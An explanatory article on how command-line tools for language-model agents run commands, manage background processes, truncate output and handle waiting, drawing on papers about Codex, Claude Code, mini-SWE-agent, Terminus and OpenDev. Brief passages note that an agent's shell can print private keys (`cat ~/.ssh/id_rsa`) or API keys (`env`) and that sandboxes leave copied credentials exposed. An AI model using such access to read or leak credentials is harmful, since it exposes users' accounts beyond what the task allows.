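# Command-line tools for language-model agents: running commands, managing background processes and signalling completion

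## How a language model uses a command line

A command-line tool for a language-model agent lets a language model operate a computer by writing commands as text. A language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. On its own, it can explain how to repair a web page but cannot open the file. With a command-line tool, a second program extracts the commands from the model's text, runs them on a computer and returns their output to the model. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code depend on such a tool. Its three parts let the model run a command, start programs that keep running in the background and check on them later, and declare the task finished.

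### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next one. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the program that carries out the model's actions, returns the results and enforces limits. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, and a user can change the model inside them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current directory and the user's request. The model then produces a response. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. If the response is an ordinary message to the user, the loop stops. An action and its result make up a step, and the full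 record of the steps in a run is called its trajectory.

A language model writes commands as text, and a separate program, called the harness, runs them. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself" and gives the example of a user who wants a list of the Python files in a directory. The model replies with a short structured text that names the tool, `bash`, and the command, `ls *.py`. The developer's program must then run the command and send back the two file names as the next message. Other harnesses use other formats. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a system for training models on command-line tasks, the model writes its command between two text tags, after any reasoning it includes, and the harness replies with a note of success or failure followed by the output.

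Turning text into action takes very little code. The paper on *OpenHands*, an open-source platform for agents (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), includes a minimal agent of a few dozen lines. The agent sends the history to the model, then checks in turn whether the reply is a signal to finish, a shell command, Python code or a browser action. It treats anything else as a message to the user.

During a run, the model therefore learns about the computer only through the prompt, which must fit in the context window. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are short fragments of text. It has to hold the instructions, every command and every output, and leave room for the response. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and exhaust it. Resending the history at every step also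 takes a lot of computation. If each step adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* steps sends roughly *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. A run of a hundred steps that add 1,000 tokens each ends with a prompt of 100,000 tokens but sends about five million in total. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation by caching the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

When the prompt grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code also summarises the history, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. A single command can also print enough to fill the context window, so harnesses truncate long outputs. By default, Claude Code reads at most 30,000 characters of a command's output.

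### Shells, processes and exit codes

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs them. On Linux it is often bash. *What is a shell?*, a section of the GNU Project's bash manual, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. The programming language matters for agents because a single line of shell text can combine several programs, repeat an operation over a thousand files, or write a new program and run it.

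Each running program is a process, and a process may start further processes. When an agent runs a test suite, the shell is one process, the test program is another, and the tests may launch more. A process normally writes its results to standard output and its error messages and diagnostics to standard error. Anthropic's sample code for the bash tool merges the two, so an error message appears at the point in the output where the error occurred.

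When a process ends, it returns a number called the exit code. Zero means success and anything else means failure. The GNU Project's *Exit Status* explains that this convention leaves one code for success and many for different kinds of failure. Bash returns 127 if it cannot find a command and 126 if it finds the command but cannot execute it. If a signal from the operating system kills the process, bash returns 128 plus the signal's number, so the kill signal (number 9) produces exit code 137.

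These codes are conventions, and a harness can misread them. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which doesn't mean the search failed. Claude Code accepts a 1 as a valid result from a short list of commands, according to Anthropic's reference for the product's tools. It treats a 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `cmp`, which returns 1 when two files differ. Some harnesses leave out the code. Anthropic's minimal sample session returns only the printed text, so the model has to infer from the wording whether the command worked.

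### A worked example: repairing a web application

Wang and colleagues show part of a run in which an agent writes a small web application, starts it and looks at the page. In a slightly altered version of that run, a file `app.py` should serve a web page with the numbers from 1 to 10, but the page stops at 9. A test in `test_app.py` requests the page over the network and checks the numbers, so it can pass only while the server is running. The user asks the agent to make the test pass.

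1. The agent reads the files with `cat app.py test_app.py`. The harness returns their contents, which include the expression `range(1, 10)`. In Python that range ends at 9.
2. It edits the application with `sed -i 's/range(1, 10)/range(1, 11)/' app.py`, a command that replaces one piece of text with another. Nothing comes back except exit code 0. That zero means only that `sed` ran without an error, and it would be the same if the text to replace had not been in the file.
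3. It starts the server with `python3 app.py > server.log 2>&1 &`. The middle of this line sends standard output and standard error to a file, `server.log`. The ampersand at the end puts the process in the background. The shell prints `[1] 124`, which, as the GNU Project explains, gives a job number and the process's identifying number.
4. It reads the log with `cat server.log` and finds a line reporting that the server is running at port 5000 of the same machine.
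5. It runs the test with `pytest test_app.py`. The output reports one test passed, and the exit code is 0.
6. It writes a message to the user that the page now shows all ten numbers. The message contains no command, so the harness ends the run. Other harnesses require an explicit finish action.

The third step needs the ampersand because a server runs until something stops it. Without the ampersand, the command would never return and the agent could not go on to the test. With it, the shell does not wait for the command and returns status 0 at once, according to the GNU Project's *Lists of Commands*. The status is 0 even if the server crashes a moment later, for instance because another program already occupies port 5000. The agent can find out whether the server crashed only by reading the log, which may still be empty if the agent reads it too early. The example also leaves process 124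 running, because no step stops it.

### Why a shell reaches so far

Most tools that a developer can give a model are narrow. One of the sample tools that Bolin lists, for example, can only return weather forecasts, however badly a model uses it. The shell tool in the same list is defined the same way, with a name, a description and a few parameters, but its only required parameter, the command, can be any text that a shell will accept.

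A command's effect depends on the account that the shell runs under. The operating system generally gives a process the permissions of the account that started it, so the agent's commands can use every program and file available to that account. The files often include credentials, such as keys for logging in to other machines, passwords in configuration files and access tokens for cloud services. With these, the agent can also act beyond the computer itself. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In the web-server example, the tool that ran `cat app.py` would in the same way have run `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which prints a private login key.

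Shell commands are also harder to undo than actions through a dedicated tool. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its own editing tool changes it, so the user can rewind the change. According to Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, rewinding does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the editing tool had already worked on that file in the same conversation. This protection would not cover the `sed` command in step 2.

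A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs a command can reach. OpenHands creates a Docker container, in effect a small separate Linux system, for each session and makes the user's chosen working directory available inside it. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Codex runs its own shell tool in one, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to provide their own protection. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still do whatever the account allows, so a credential copied there is as exposed as it was before.

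### From tool use to terminal agents

The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) defines a terminal agent by three tests. Running commands must be the agent's main means of progress, their output must shape what it does next, and taking the terminal away must substantially change its behaviour. The tests apply to a particular workload, so the same product may pass on one job and fail on another. The web-server repair passes all three. A program that reads some code once and prints a correction fails, as does a chatbot that merely opens in a terminal window.

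The survey describes the history of these systems as four overlapping shifts of emphasis. Early work such as ReAct (2022) and Toolformer (2023) let models call tools such as a search engine or a calculator and use the results in the text that followed. A workspace where changes to files persist from one action to the next was not yet central to the design.

In 2024 researchers turned to the form of the actions a model can take. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new category of computer user and need software built for them. Their system, which gave the model special commands for finding and editing code, solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. OpenHands, from the same year, put a shell, a Python session and a browser in one persistent environment.

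In the third shift, researchers began to train and test models on using the terminal itself. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and *Endless Terminals* supplies such tasks for training. Companies also released command-line agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, which OpenAI launched in April 2025. Much of this work returned to a simple interface. The instructions in *Endless Terminals* are little more than to run one command per turn, avoid interactive programs and check the solution before finishing.

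Most recently, researchers have begun to optimise the harness directly, including how it shortens the history, presents results and asks for approval. A model's score on command-line tasks depends on the harness it runs in. Bin and colleagues ran three harnesses on the same 80 repair tasks with two models from one family. The best harness solved up to 21 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst, while switching models changed each harness's result by at most 2.5 points. They ran each combination only once, and less closely related models might have differed more.

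### What different kinds of evidence can show

If the agent in the web-server example failed, the hidden tests, which grade a run and which the agent never sees, would record the failure but not its cause. The trajectory would show whether the edit missed its target, the server crashed or the agent never ran the test. Bin and colleagues describe a similar run in which an agent repeatedly tried to build a Python package and ended without checking that Python could load it. The grader then reported the package missing. Recorded runs are good for finding and counting such faults but less useful for identifying their causes, since runs from different sources usually differ in model, harness and task all at once.

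Controlled comparisons hold the model and the tasks fixed and change one part of the interface. For example, a researcher could remove background commands and count how many more repairs fail. Stopping experiments measure how often an agent declares success while the page is still wrong, or keeps going after the work is done.

An agent can pass every test and still delete a database along the way, so assessing harm requires evidence beyond task success. Bin and colleagues find that benchmarks mostly measure task success and safe conduct in separate settings. Incident reports show that a kind of damage can happen with real permissions and real data, but not how often, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. Safety tests can measure a rate by putting many agents in situations where a harmful command is available or tempting, but the rate applies only to the situations the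 testers thought of. Tests of safeguards count how many dangerous commands a filter, a sandbox or an approval prompt stops, and ideally how many harmless ones it obstructs.

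## Three ways to run a command

Suppose the web application from the earlier example is in `site`, a subdirectory of the agent's starting directory. The server is already running, and the agent needs to run the test. It runs `cd site` to change the current directory, then `pytest test_app.py`. Whether the second command finds the test file depends on how the harness runs commands. Some harnesses start a new process for each command, some keep one shell open for the whole run, and others type commands into a terminal and copy what appears on its screen.

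### A new process for every command

mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source agent by the Princeton and Stanford researchers who created SWE-bench and SWE-agent. Bash is its only tool. According to mini-SWE-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the project's own description, the main class takes about 100 lines of Python.

Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, give the code that runs a command. The harness hands the model's text to `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts a new process, waits for it to end and collects what it printed. The process is a shell, which carries out the command and exits. The two commands then go as follows:

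1. The agent sends `cd site`. A new shell starts in the original directory, moves to `site` and exits. The model receives return code 0 and no output.
2. The agent sends `pytest test_app.py`. Another new shell starts, again in the original directory, which contains no such file. The model receives return code 4 and a message that pytest could not find the file.

The first step correctly returned zero because `cd` succeeded, but its effect ended with the shell. Environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start, are also lost, but files remain. To run the test, the agent has to put both commands into one action, `cd site && pytest test_app.py`, where `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* recommends such prefixes and notes that some models, including Claude, add them without being told.

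*Notes on mini-swe-agent*, by Gulati, includes a complete run from 2025 in which the agent checks a mathematical conjecture for every number up to a million. The prompt warns the model that changes of directory do not persist, and after each command the model sees the return code followed by the output. Some commands make the return code less informative. For example, the agent searches for existing code with `grep -RIn "collatz" . || true`. A search without a match would normally return 1, but `|| true` makes the command return 0 even when `grep` fails. The model sees a 0 and empty output, and it would see the same 0 if `grep` had hit an error.

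This design makes it easy to know when a command has ended, because the operating system reports a process's end and exit code to the program that started it.

Programs that ask for input are a problem because nobody answers them. If the agent opens the text editor `vim`, the editor waits for keystrokes until the timeout, which is 30 seconds in the tutorial's code. The harness then adds the error message to the history so that the model can try something else. Lieret and colleagues prevent some of these cases by having the harness set the variable `PAGER` to `cat`. Many programs show long text in a pager, a viewer that waits for a key after each screenful, and this setting makes them print everything at once.

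The only change needed to run commands in a sandbox is for the harness to call `docker exec`, which runs a command inside an existing container, instead of `subprocess.run`. The harness itself stays outside the container, and no shell has to survive from one call to the next. This change can also protect the key for the model provider's service. The tutorial suggests storing that key in an environment variable, and its local version passes all of the harness's environment variables to every command, so the agent could print the key by running `env`. `docker exec` does not pass those variables on by default.

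### One shell kept open

In the design Anthropic describes for its bash tool, the developer's program, or harness, starts one bash process and sends every command to it through a pipe, which carries text from one program to another. The working directory and environment variables therefore carry over between commands until the harness restarts the shell. In a sample session, the model runs `cd site` and receives an empty result, because `cd` prints nothing and the session does not report exit codes. The model then runs `pytest test_app.py` in `site` and reads that one test passed.

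Bash keeps running after a command ends, so its output pipe stays open and the harness needs another way to detect that the command has finished. Anthropic's sample code therefore follows each command from the model with a second one that prints a marker line. The marker contains a long random number, newly generated by the harness, that ordinary output will not contain by accident. The harness reads line by line until the marker appears, then returns everything before it.

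The sample code drops the last line of a command's output if that output does not end with a line break, because the marker lands on the same line and the code discards that line. Many web servers send replies without a final line break, so an agent that fetches the page with `curl localhost:5000` could lose its last line. If the page is a single line, the agent could lose all of it and conclude that the server had returned nothing.

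A program that waits for input blocks the whole session. The harness sends the marker command through the same pipe as the program's input, so a program that reads one line may read the marker command as input. In either case the marker never appears. Anthropic lists `vim`, `less` and password prompts among the things the session cannot run, and tells developers to set a timeout for every command. When a command times out, the harness kills the shell and everything the command started, then opens a new shell.

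The new shell starts in the original directory. If the agent repeats `pytest test_app.py`, pytest cannot find the file, just as in mini-SWE-agent. The sample code's error message mentions the 30-second timeout but not the restart, so the model is not told directly that the earlier working directory and settings are lost.

mini-SWE-agent's developers gave up persistent sessions because of trouble of this kind. They had tried to detect the end of a command by watching process numbers and by watching for the shell's prompt to return, and the mini-SWE-agent FAQ calls all of these methods "flaky". It adds that a bad command can kill the shell, as a plain `exit` does, and that interrupting a command can garble the output of later ones. Anthropic's marker is a sturdier signal than the return of the prompt, and killing the shell avoids the garbled output at the price of a lost session. The FAQ gives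 no counts of how often sessions failed. Its evidence is the developers' experience ("trust me").

Lieret and colleagues also argue that losing the directory may be an advantage. In a persistent session, the meaning of `pytest test_app.py` depends on every earlier change of directory, and the harness may have dropped those steps when it shortened the history. A command that begins with `cd /home/agent/site &&` means the same thing wherever it appears in the run. This is plausible, but they offer it as a guess. mini-SWE-agent's scores of up to 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, show that an agent can repair a lot of code without a persistent shell. The scores are weaker evidence about work that depends on a long chain of settings, such as configuring a server.

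For sandboxing, Anthropic recommends running the whole session inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer. This is slightly more complex than making separate calls to `docker exec`, because the harness has to stay connected to one shell for the entire run. If that shell dies, the state the agent built up in it is lost.

### Keystrokes typed into a terminal

Programs such as `vim` expect a keyboard and a screen. A pseudo-terminal simulates both in software, so an agent can use interactive programs much as a person does. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) introduced an agent whose only tool is a session of tmux, a program that keeps a terminal open and lets other programs type into it and copy its screen. To edit a file, the agent can run a shell command or open an editor and type.

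The later version, Terminus 2, accepts several commands at once. *Terminal-World* (2026) prints its prompt, which asks the model for an analysis, a plan and a list of keystrokes, each with a duration in seconds. For the two commands of the example, the list could look like this, with `\n` standing for the Enter key:

```
"commands": [
  {"keystrokes": "cd site\n", "duration": 0.1},
  {"keystrokes": "pytest test_app.py\n", "duration": 5}
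]
```

The harness types both lines and returns the new text on the screen, roughly as follows:

```
agent@box:~$ cd site
agent@box:~/site$ pytest test_app.py
1 passed in 0.42s
agent@box:~/site$
```

The change of directory carries over because the same shell is running behind the screen. The model can also see the current directory in this shell's prompt. In Anthropic's sample session, it would have to run `pwd` to find out.

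The harness does not detect whether either command has ended. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that Terminus 2 sends the keystrokes without waiting for the commands to complete, and captures the screen once at the end of the batch. The model estimates how long to wait and gives that as the duration. If the test takes 20 seconds and the model allowed five, the capture shows the start of pytest's report but no result. The model has to infer from the lack of a new prompt that the test is still running, and can then send empty keystrokes to get another capture.

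Sending a batch saves steps, but the model sees no result until the harness has sent the whole batch. If the agent had mistyped the directory's name, the harness would still have typed the pytest command, in the wrong directory. The screen also shows no exit codes unless the agent asks for one with `echo $?`, which prints the code of the last command. The harness has another function that runs a command in the container and returns its exit code, but *Harness Self-Evolution* points out that this function can't get the exit code of a command the harness has already typed.

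When a program prompts for input, the prompt appears on the screen and the model can type a reply. Terminal-Bench reports that Terminus can scroll, move through menus with the arrow keys and open further shells. To interrupt a program, the model sends `C-c`, which the harness should translate into a Ctrl-C keypress.

Terminus runs in a Python process outside the container and connects to the tmux session inside it. Its developers chose this arrangement because products such as Claude Code run inside the environment they work on, and installing them there is hard if the network is faulty or software packages are broken, as in some test tasks. Terminus needs only a working tmux session in the container. It never asks a person for approval. The developers consider that acceptable inside a container but call the agent inappropriate for sensitive environments.

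### The typed-input trap

Typing commands into a terminal can fail in ways that the other two designs avoid. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) ran models in Terminus 2 on 191 tasks to test whether they can break cryptographic schemes. Many of the tasks lend themselves to long computations that occupy the terminal. The agents' instructions describe a frozen terminal as the most common reason for failed runs, and explain how a long script can be lost while the agent is writing it to a file.

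Agents often write a file with a heredoc, a shell construction that treats the following lines as text until it reaches a closing marker. The agent types `cat > attack.py <<'EOF'`, then the script, then a line containing only `EOF`. Take a script of 300 lines with 40 characters each, 12,000 characters in all, and a solver program that is still running in the terminal:

1. The harness types the whole script. The solver is not reading its input, so the operating system stores the keystrokes in a buffer.
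2. The buffer holds about 4 KB, or roughly the first 100 lines. The system silently drops the rest, often from the middle of a line.
3. The solver finishes and the shell starts to read the buffer. It never finds the closing `EOF`, which was in the part that the system dropped.
4. The shell goes on waiting for the marker. Bash does not run `cat` until it has the complete text, so `attack.py` does not exist yet, and the agent's next command becomes another line of the unfinished script.

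No error message appears at any point. The screen may show only the `>` that bash prints when it expects more text.

Fluri and colleagues tell the agents to check for a fresh shell prompt before pasting anything, to keep each heredoc well under about 100 lines and to write longer files in several pieces. They also tell the agents to count the lines with `wc -l` or look at the end of the file afterwards. These precautions take little effort, but they depend on the model reading the screen correctly each time.

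The agent may not be able to recover a frozen terminal. A program deep in a heavy calculation may not react to Ctrl-C for minutes, and some harnesses type the literal characters `C-c` into the program instead of sending an interrupt. Under the instructions, the agent should stop typing if one careful attempt changes nothing, because more keystrokes only add to the garbage in the buffer. The agent may then have no usable terminal for the rest of the run, and the grader checks only the files already on disk. For this reason, the agent is also instructed to write a placeholder version of the required files early on. The instructions include no figures on how often terminals froze or how much the advice helped.

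This problem cannot occur in the same form in mini-SWE-agent, because the harness passes the complete command to a new process. It also does not occur in Anthropic's sample session, where a full pipe makes the sender wait instead of dropping text. Another solution is to keep file contents out of the shell. *SETA* (2026), a system for training terminal agents, has a separate tool that copies the text into the container as a file, which also avoids errors with quotation marks and other special characters. But shell buffers are not the only place where a long text can lose its end without warning. *Resilient Write* (2026) also lists connection limits and an overflowing context window, so the finished file is worth checking in every design.

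### Cutting long output

Text can also get lost on the way back to the model, and harnesses differ in which part of a long output they keep.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the command line. OpenDev runs ordinary commands through pipes and reserves pseudo-terminals for programs that it moves to the background, such as web servers. Before running a command, it sets up automatic answers to package managers' confirmation prompts. It also makes Python print output immediately rather than buffering it. OpenDev's idle limit is 60 seconds without output, and foreground commands can run for at most 600 seconds. The idle limit applies to programs that are waiting for an answer, but a slow calculation that prints nothing can also reach it.

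OpenDev returns up to 30,000 characters of output in full. Above that, it keeps the first and last 10,000 and puts a note between them, so an output of 30,001 characters loses 10,001. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) avoids this jump. It shows everything below 10,000 characters and otherwise the first and last 5,000, so the number of characters removed rises gradually from zero. Its message also states how many characters are missing and advises the model to try a command that prints less.

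Both systems keep the beginning and end of the output because those parts often matter most. A compiler's first error may have caused all the later ones, and a test program usually prints its summary last. Anthropic's sample code keeps only the first 100 lines, so a long test run would lose its summary. In the forum thread *Terminal output truncated*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that about 85 KB was missing from the beginning instead. The user had wanted the model to read a script's full output, and one reply suggested sending it to a file.

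Some harnesses automatically save long outputs to a file and show the model only part of them. If an output is longer than 1,000 characters, *SETA* shows the first and last 500 and saves the full text in a file inside the container. The harness in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) saves the output of every command, whatever its length. If an output exceeds a threshold, the model sees its beginning, a notice with the full size and the location of the file, and its end. The agent can then search the file with `grep` or filter it with a program. Without the file, it would have to run the command again to see the rest, which takes time and may be unsafe if the command changed something, for example by adding records to a database.

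OpenDev also gradually removes older outputs to make room in the context window. According to Bui, recent outputs stay complete, but older ones become eligible for masking once the prompt passes 80 percent of the token budget. OpenDev eventually stores them on disk and leaves only a reference in the history, so a result that the model saw in full at step 5 may no longer be in its context at step 80.

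For a log of 200,000 characters, OpenDev's first truncation shows the model 10 percent of the text, *Live-SWE-agent* 5 percent and *SETA* half a percent. The omitted middle can contain what the model needs. Pytest, for instance, prints the details of each failure before its final summary, so after a long run with many failures the model may see which tests failed but not why. If a search finds a file in 500 places and the relevant one is in the middle, a model that mistakes the visible part for the whole list will conclude that it does not exist.

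A saved file removes these losses only if the agent opens it and searches for the right words. A search for "error" misses a line that reads "connection refused". Agents also leave useful files unopened. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each Terminal-Bench task in its working directory, in a file named `solution.sh`. The agents came across the file in 79 to 81 percent of runs but read, ran or otherwise referred to it in only 37 to 50 percent. Agents may well open saved output more often, because the truncation notice describes what the file contains, whereas the solution files were unexpected.

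## Starting, reading and stopping background processes

If the agent in the web-application example had left out the ampersand, the harness would have waited for a server that never exits. In mini-SWE-agent, the 30-second timeout would then have stopped the command, normally along with the server, and the test would still have failed. A longer timeout would only have delayed the failure. Bui reports that OpenDev's first version had this fault. It ran commands through the same Python function with a fixed timeout, so it always killed development servers when they reached the limit.

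Long computations do end, but often after the timeout. Fluri and colleagues weakened many of the ciphers in their benchmark so that an attack of 2^30 to 2^40 operations should break the easiest versions. At a billion operations a second, 2^30 operations take about one second, 2^40 about 18 minutes, and 2^45 almost ten hours. An agent that has just written such an attack may not know which of these running times to expect.

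In the worked example, the redirection to `server.log` matters as much as the ampersand. Without it, the server inherits the shell's output pipe, and a harness that reads until the pipe closes will keep waiting after the shell has exited. With both, the agent can continue, but it has to remember process number 124 and the name of the log, check on the server and eventually stop it. If the harness shortens the history, the process number and log name may be lost.

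A background manager is the part of a harness that keeps this record for the agent, but some harnesses have none. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives advice based on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It discusses Pi, an open-source harness that deliberately leaves background shell execution out of its core. Pi also documents no built-in way to detach from a running tool and check on it later by an identifier. A team that needs this has to connect an external job service or write its own tools for submitting and checking jobs.

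### A terminal stuck for 82 minutes

When a program doesn't return, an agent that types into a terminal can lose more than one command. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, gave coding agents the seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, from tracking flies in video to statistical tests. The agents had six hours for a single stage and 24 hours for the whole pipeline, and several stages involved training a model or processing long videos.

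An agent running in Terminus 2 started a slow script, then typed the next script into the same terminal as a heredoc. The screen froze on a line of Python. The agent sent Ctrl-C several times, typed the heredoc's closing marker and tried Ctrl-D, but the screen didn't change. The shell prompt came back after 82 minutes, during which the agent made more than a hundred model calls that accomplished nothing.

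This is the typed-input trap that Fluri and colleagues warn about. Against their advice, the agent pasted into a busy terminal and kept typing after its first interrupt had failed. We can't tell from the log whether the terminal would have recovered sooner if the agent had left it alone, but waiting would at least have used fewer tokens.

The case was extreme, but shells temporarily stopped responding in 5 of the 42 Terminus 2 runs. Horstmann and colleagues found that the agents used many tokens reporting that they were stuck.

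### Three ways into the background

In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks for a command to run in the background. Claude Code's shell tool has an option for this. In the neuroscience logs, an agent used it to start a training run. The harness immediately returned an identifier, `b8zoyk509`, and the location of a file that would collect the output. The agent then wrote another part of the pipeline while the model trained.

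This depends on the agent predicting that a command will take a long time. That is easy for a web server, but the agent may have to guess for a script it has just written.

OpenDev leaves less to the agent. Before running a command, it compares the text with 16 patterns for common server frameworks and runs the command in the background if one matches. It also collects the first 20 seconds of output and writes it to the task's output file. This helps with a problem from the worked example, where the log could still be empty when the agent read it. If port 5000 is already taken, the server usually fails within a second or two, so the error message will be in the file when the agent first reads it.

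Patterns can only match a command's text. A command that starts a server through a project's own script, such as `./run.sh`, may match none of them. The server then stays in the foreground until it reaches OpenDev's 60-second idle limit or 600-second absolute limit. If it logs a line for every request, it could stay there for the full ten minutes. Patterns can also wrongly send a short command to the background. In most projects `npm start` launches a server, but in some it runs a short program whose result the agent needs at once.

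The third way requires no prediction. The harness runs every command in the foreground and moves it to the background, instead of killing it, if it reaches its time limit. Claude Code can do this. This helps most with slow commands that would have finished. If a training run needs 25 minutes and the harness kills it after ten, the agent loses ten minutes of computation and has to start again. If the harness moves it to the background, the run continues. However, the agent waits for the full time limit whenever it starts a server as an ordinary command. A program waiting for a password also moves to the background, where it may sit unnoticed, whereas OpenDev's idle limit would have ended it after a minute.

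These methods can work together. A harness can offer the option, recognise the obvious servers and use the time limit for everything else.

Agents differ in how readily they use background commands. Horstmann and colleagues ran the whole fly pipeline six times with Claude Code and six times with Codex. In all six Claude Code runs, the agent started a long job, worked on something else and returned to it. The Codex agents ran the same long stages one after another in the foreground in all six of their runs. The two groups also used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the harnesses themselves. None of the twelve runs passed the final statistical stage, including those that worked in parallel. The Claude Code runs took five to seven hours on average and the Codex runs about one hour or less, partly because the Codex agents often settled for simpler solutions.

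Running commands in parallel also creates conflicts. Two background jobs may write to the same file, or a new command may change data that an earlier one is still reading. With laboratory equipment, such conflicts can cause physical damage. Du and colleagues recommend that the tools mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands until it is free, but a shell has no such check for ordinary files.

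### Identifier, output and status

An agent needs an identifier for each command it runs in the background. OpenDev gives each task a random one of seven hexadecimal digits, with about 268 million possible values. The operating system's process numbers are shorter, but the system reuses them after a process ends, so an agent using an old number could read about or kill an unrelated program.

OpenDev connects the process to a pseudo-terminal, and a separate thread copies everything the process prints into a file named after the identifier. OpenDev uses a pseudo-terminal because many programs print line by line to a screen but buffer their output when they write to a pipe. Before Bui added the pseudo-terminal, some programs showed nothing until they ended, so a working server looked the same as a frozen one.

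A task starts as running, then becomes completed if its exit code is zero, failed if the code is anything else, or killed if a signal ended it. The agent can list all tasks with their process numbers, states and running times. The state shows whether the process exists, but a running server can still return an error for every page, so the agent has to request a page to find out whether the application works.

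For output, OpenDev has a tool that returns the last 100 lines of a task's file. This keeps each answer short, but it takes no account of what the agent has already read:

- If the server has printed 10 lines since the last check, the agent gets those 10 and 90 that it has seen before.
- If the server has printed 500 lines, the agent gets the last 100 and misses 400.

Rereading old output wastes space in the context window. An agent that checks a quiet server 20 times could add the same 100 lines to its history 20 times. Skipping output can hide the first error in a long chain of errors. A process manager avoids both problems by storing the position where the last read ended and returning only what follows. An agent that knows where the output file is can do the same in the shell. If it has read 500 lines, `tail -n +501` prints the rest, and the agent can add a limit in case the rest is long.

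When a task ends, OpenDev updates the status display at the bottom of the user's screen, but the model can act on this news only if the harness also puts a message into the prompt. Sema Code, an open-source agent engine that other programs can embed, sends its host program a continuous stream of events, including pieces of text, tool results and permission requests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose this design so that the host would not have to poll, that is, check repeatedly for updates.

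Sema Code's background manager also separates permission to run a task from permission to observe it. This is useful when several agents share a session. For example, a helper agent that looks for errors in a server's log needs to read the output, but doesn't need to restart the server or start a new one.

### What waiting costs

An agent can wait for a background process in several ways, and which one uses the fewest turns depends on how long the wait is. A turn here means one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) calculates how many turns each method uses.

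Suppose a build takes 20 minutes and the agent checks on it once a minute, so it makes *n* = 20 checks. Each turn has a basic cost *c*. Each check also lengthens the history that every later turn has to process. If one extra turn of history adds *h* to the cost of a turn, the first check costs *c* + *h*, the second *c* + 2*h*, and so on up to *c* + *nh*. The total is

*nc* + *h*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *nc* + *hn*(*n* + 1)/2.

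With *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.02, the 20 checks cost 20 + 0.02 × 210 = 24.2.

Instead of polling, the agent can register what it is waiting for and end its turn. The model is not called again until the build finishes and a message starts a new turn. This takes one turn to post the request and one to resume, so the cost is 2*c*, or 2 in this example, and it would be the same if the build took 20 hours. Polling is cheaper only if the first check finds the build finished, since one check costs 1.02 and two cost 2.06.

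With these values, the cost of the history overtakes the basic cost at about 100 checks, when the total is 201, and makes up most of the total for longer waits. Reusing cached computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, as Codex does, would lower the figures but not change the shape of the curve.

The agent can also poll less often. If it doubles the interval each time, it checks after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. These five checks cost 5.3 instead of 24.2, but the agent finds out 11 minutes late that the 20-minute build is done. With a check every minute, the average delay is half a minute.

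For a short wait, holding the call open takes fewer turns than any of these methods. The agent runs the build as an ordinary command, and the harness returns the result in the same turn. Hunt and colleagues therefore keep this option for calls that take a few seconds. The method fails when the wait exceeds the harness's limit. OpenDev's absolute limit, for example, would stop the 20-minute build halfway. The agent also can't do other work while the call is open.

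Hunt and colleagues tested the model in 400 simulated runs in which a small language model waited for a job to return a six-character code. The polling agents checked the job every 15 simulated minutes. The table gives the average number of tokens per task.

| Way of waiting | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with the full history | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
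| Polling with only the current status | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| Holding the call open | 288 | failed | failed | failed |
| A script that calls the agent once | 203 | 204 | 202 | 212 |
| The Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 923 |

The calls failed at one hour because Hunt and colleagues assumed a 60-minute timeout. Their own system, the Agent Board, is a shared table on which agents write what they are waiting for. A second model, the Board Keeper, reads the table whenever something finishes and decides which agents to wake. The system's cost stays flat, as the formula predicts, and polling with the full history costs about 165 times as much after 24 hours. The formula also predicts that the two cost the same after two checks, but they cost the same after four, at one hour. Writing a note and having a second model read the table cost more than the formula allows for.

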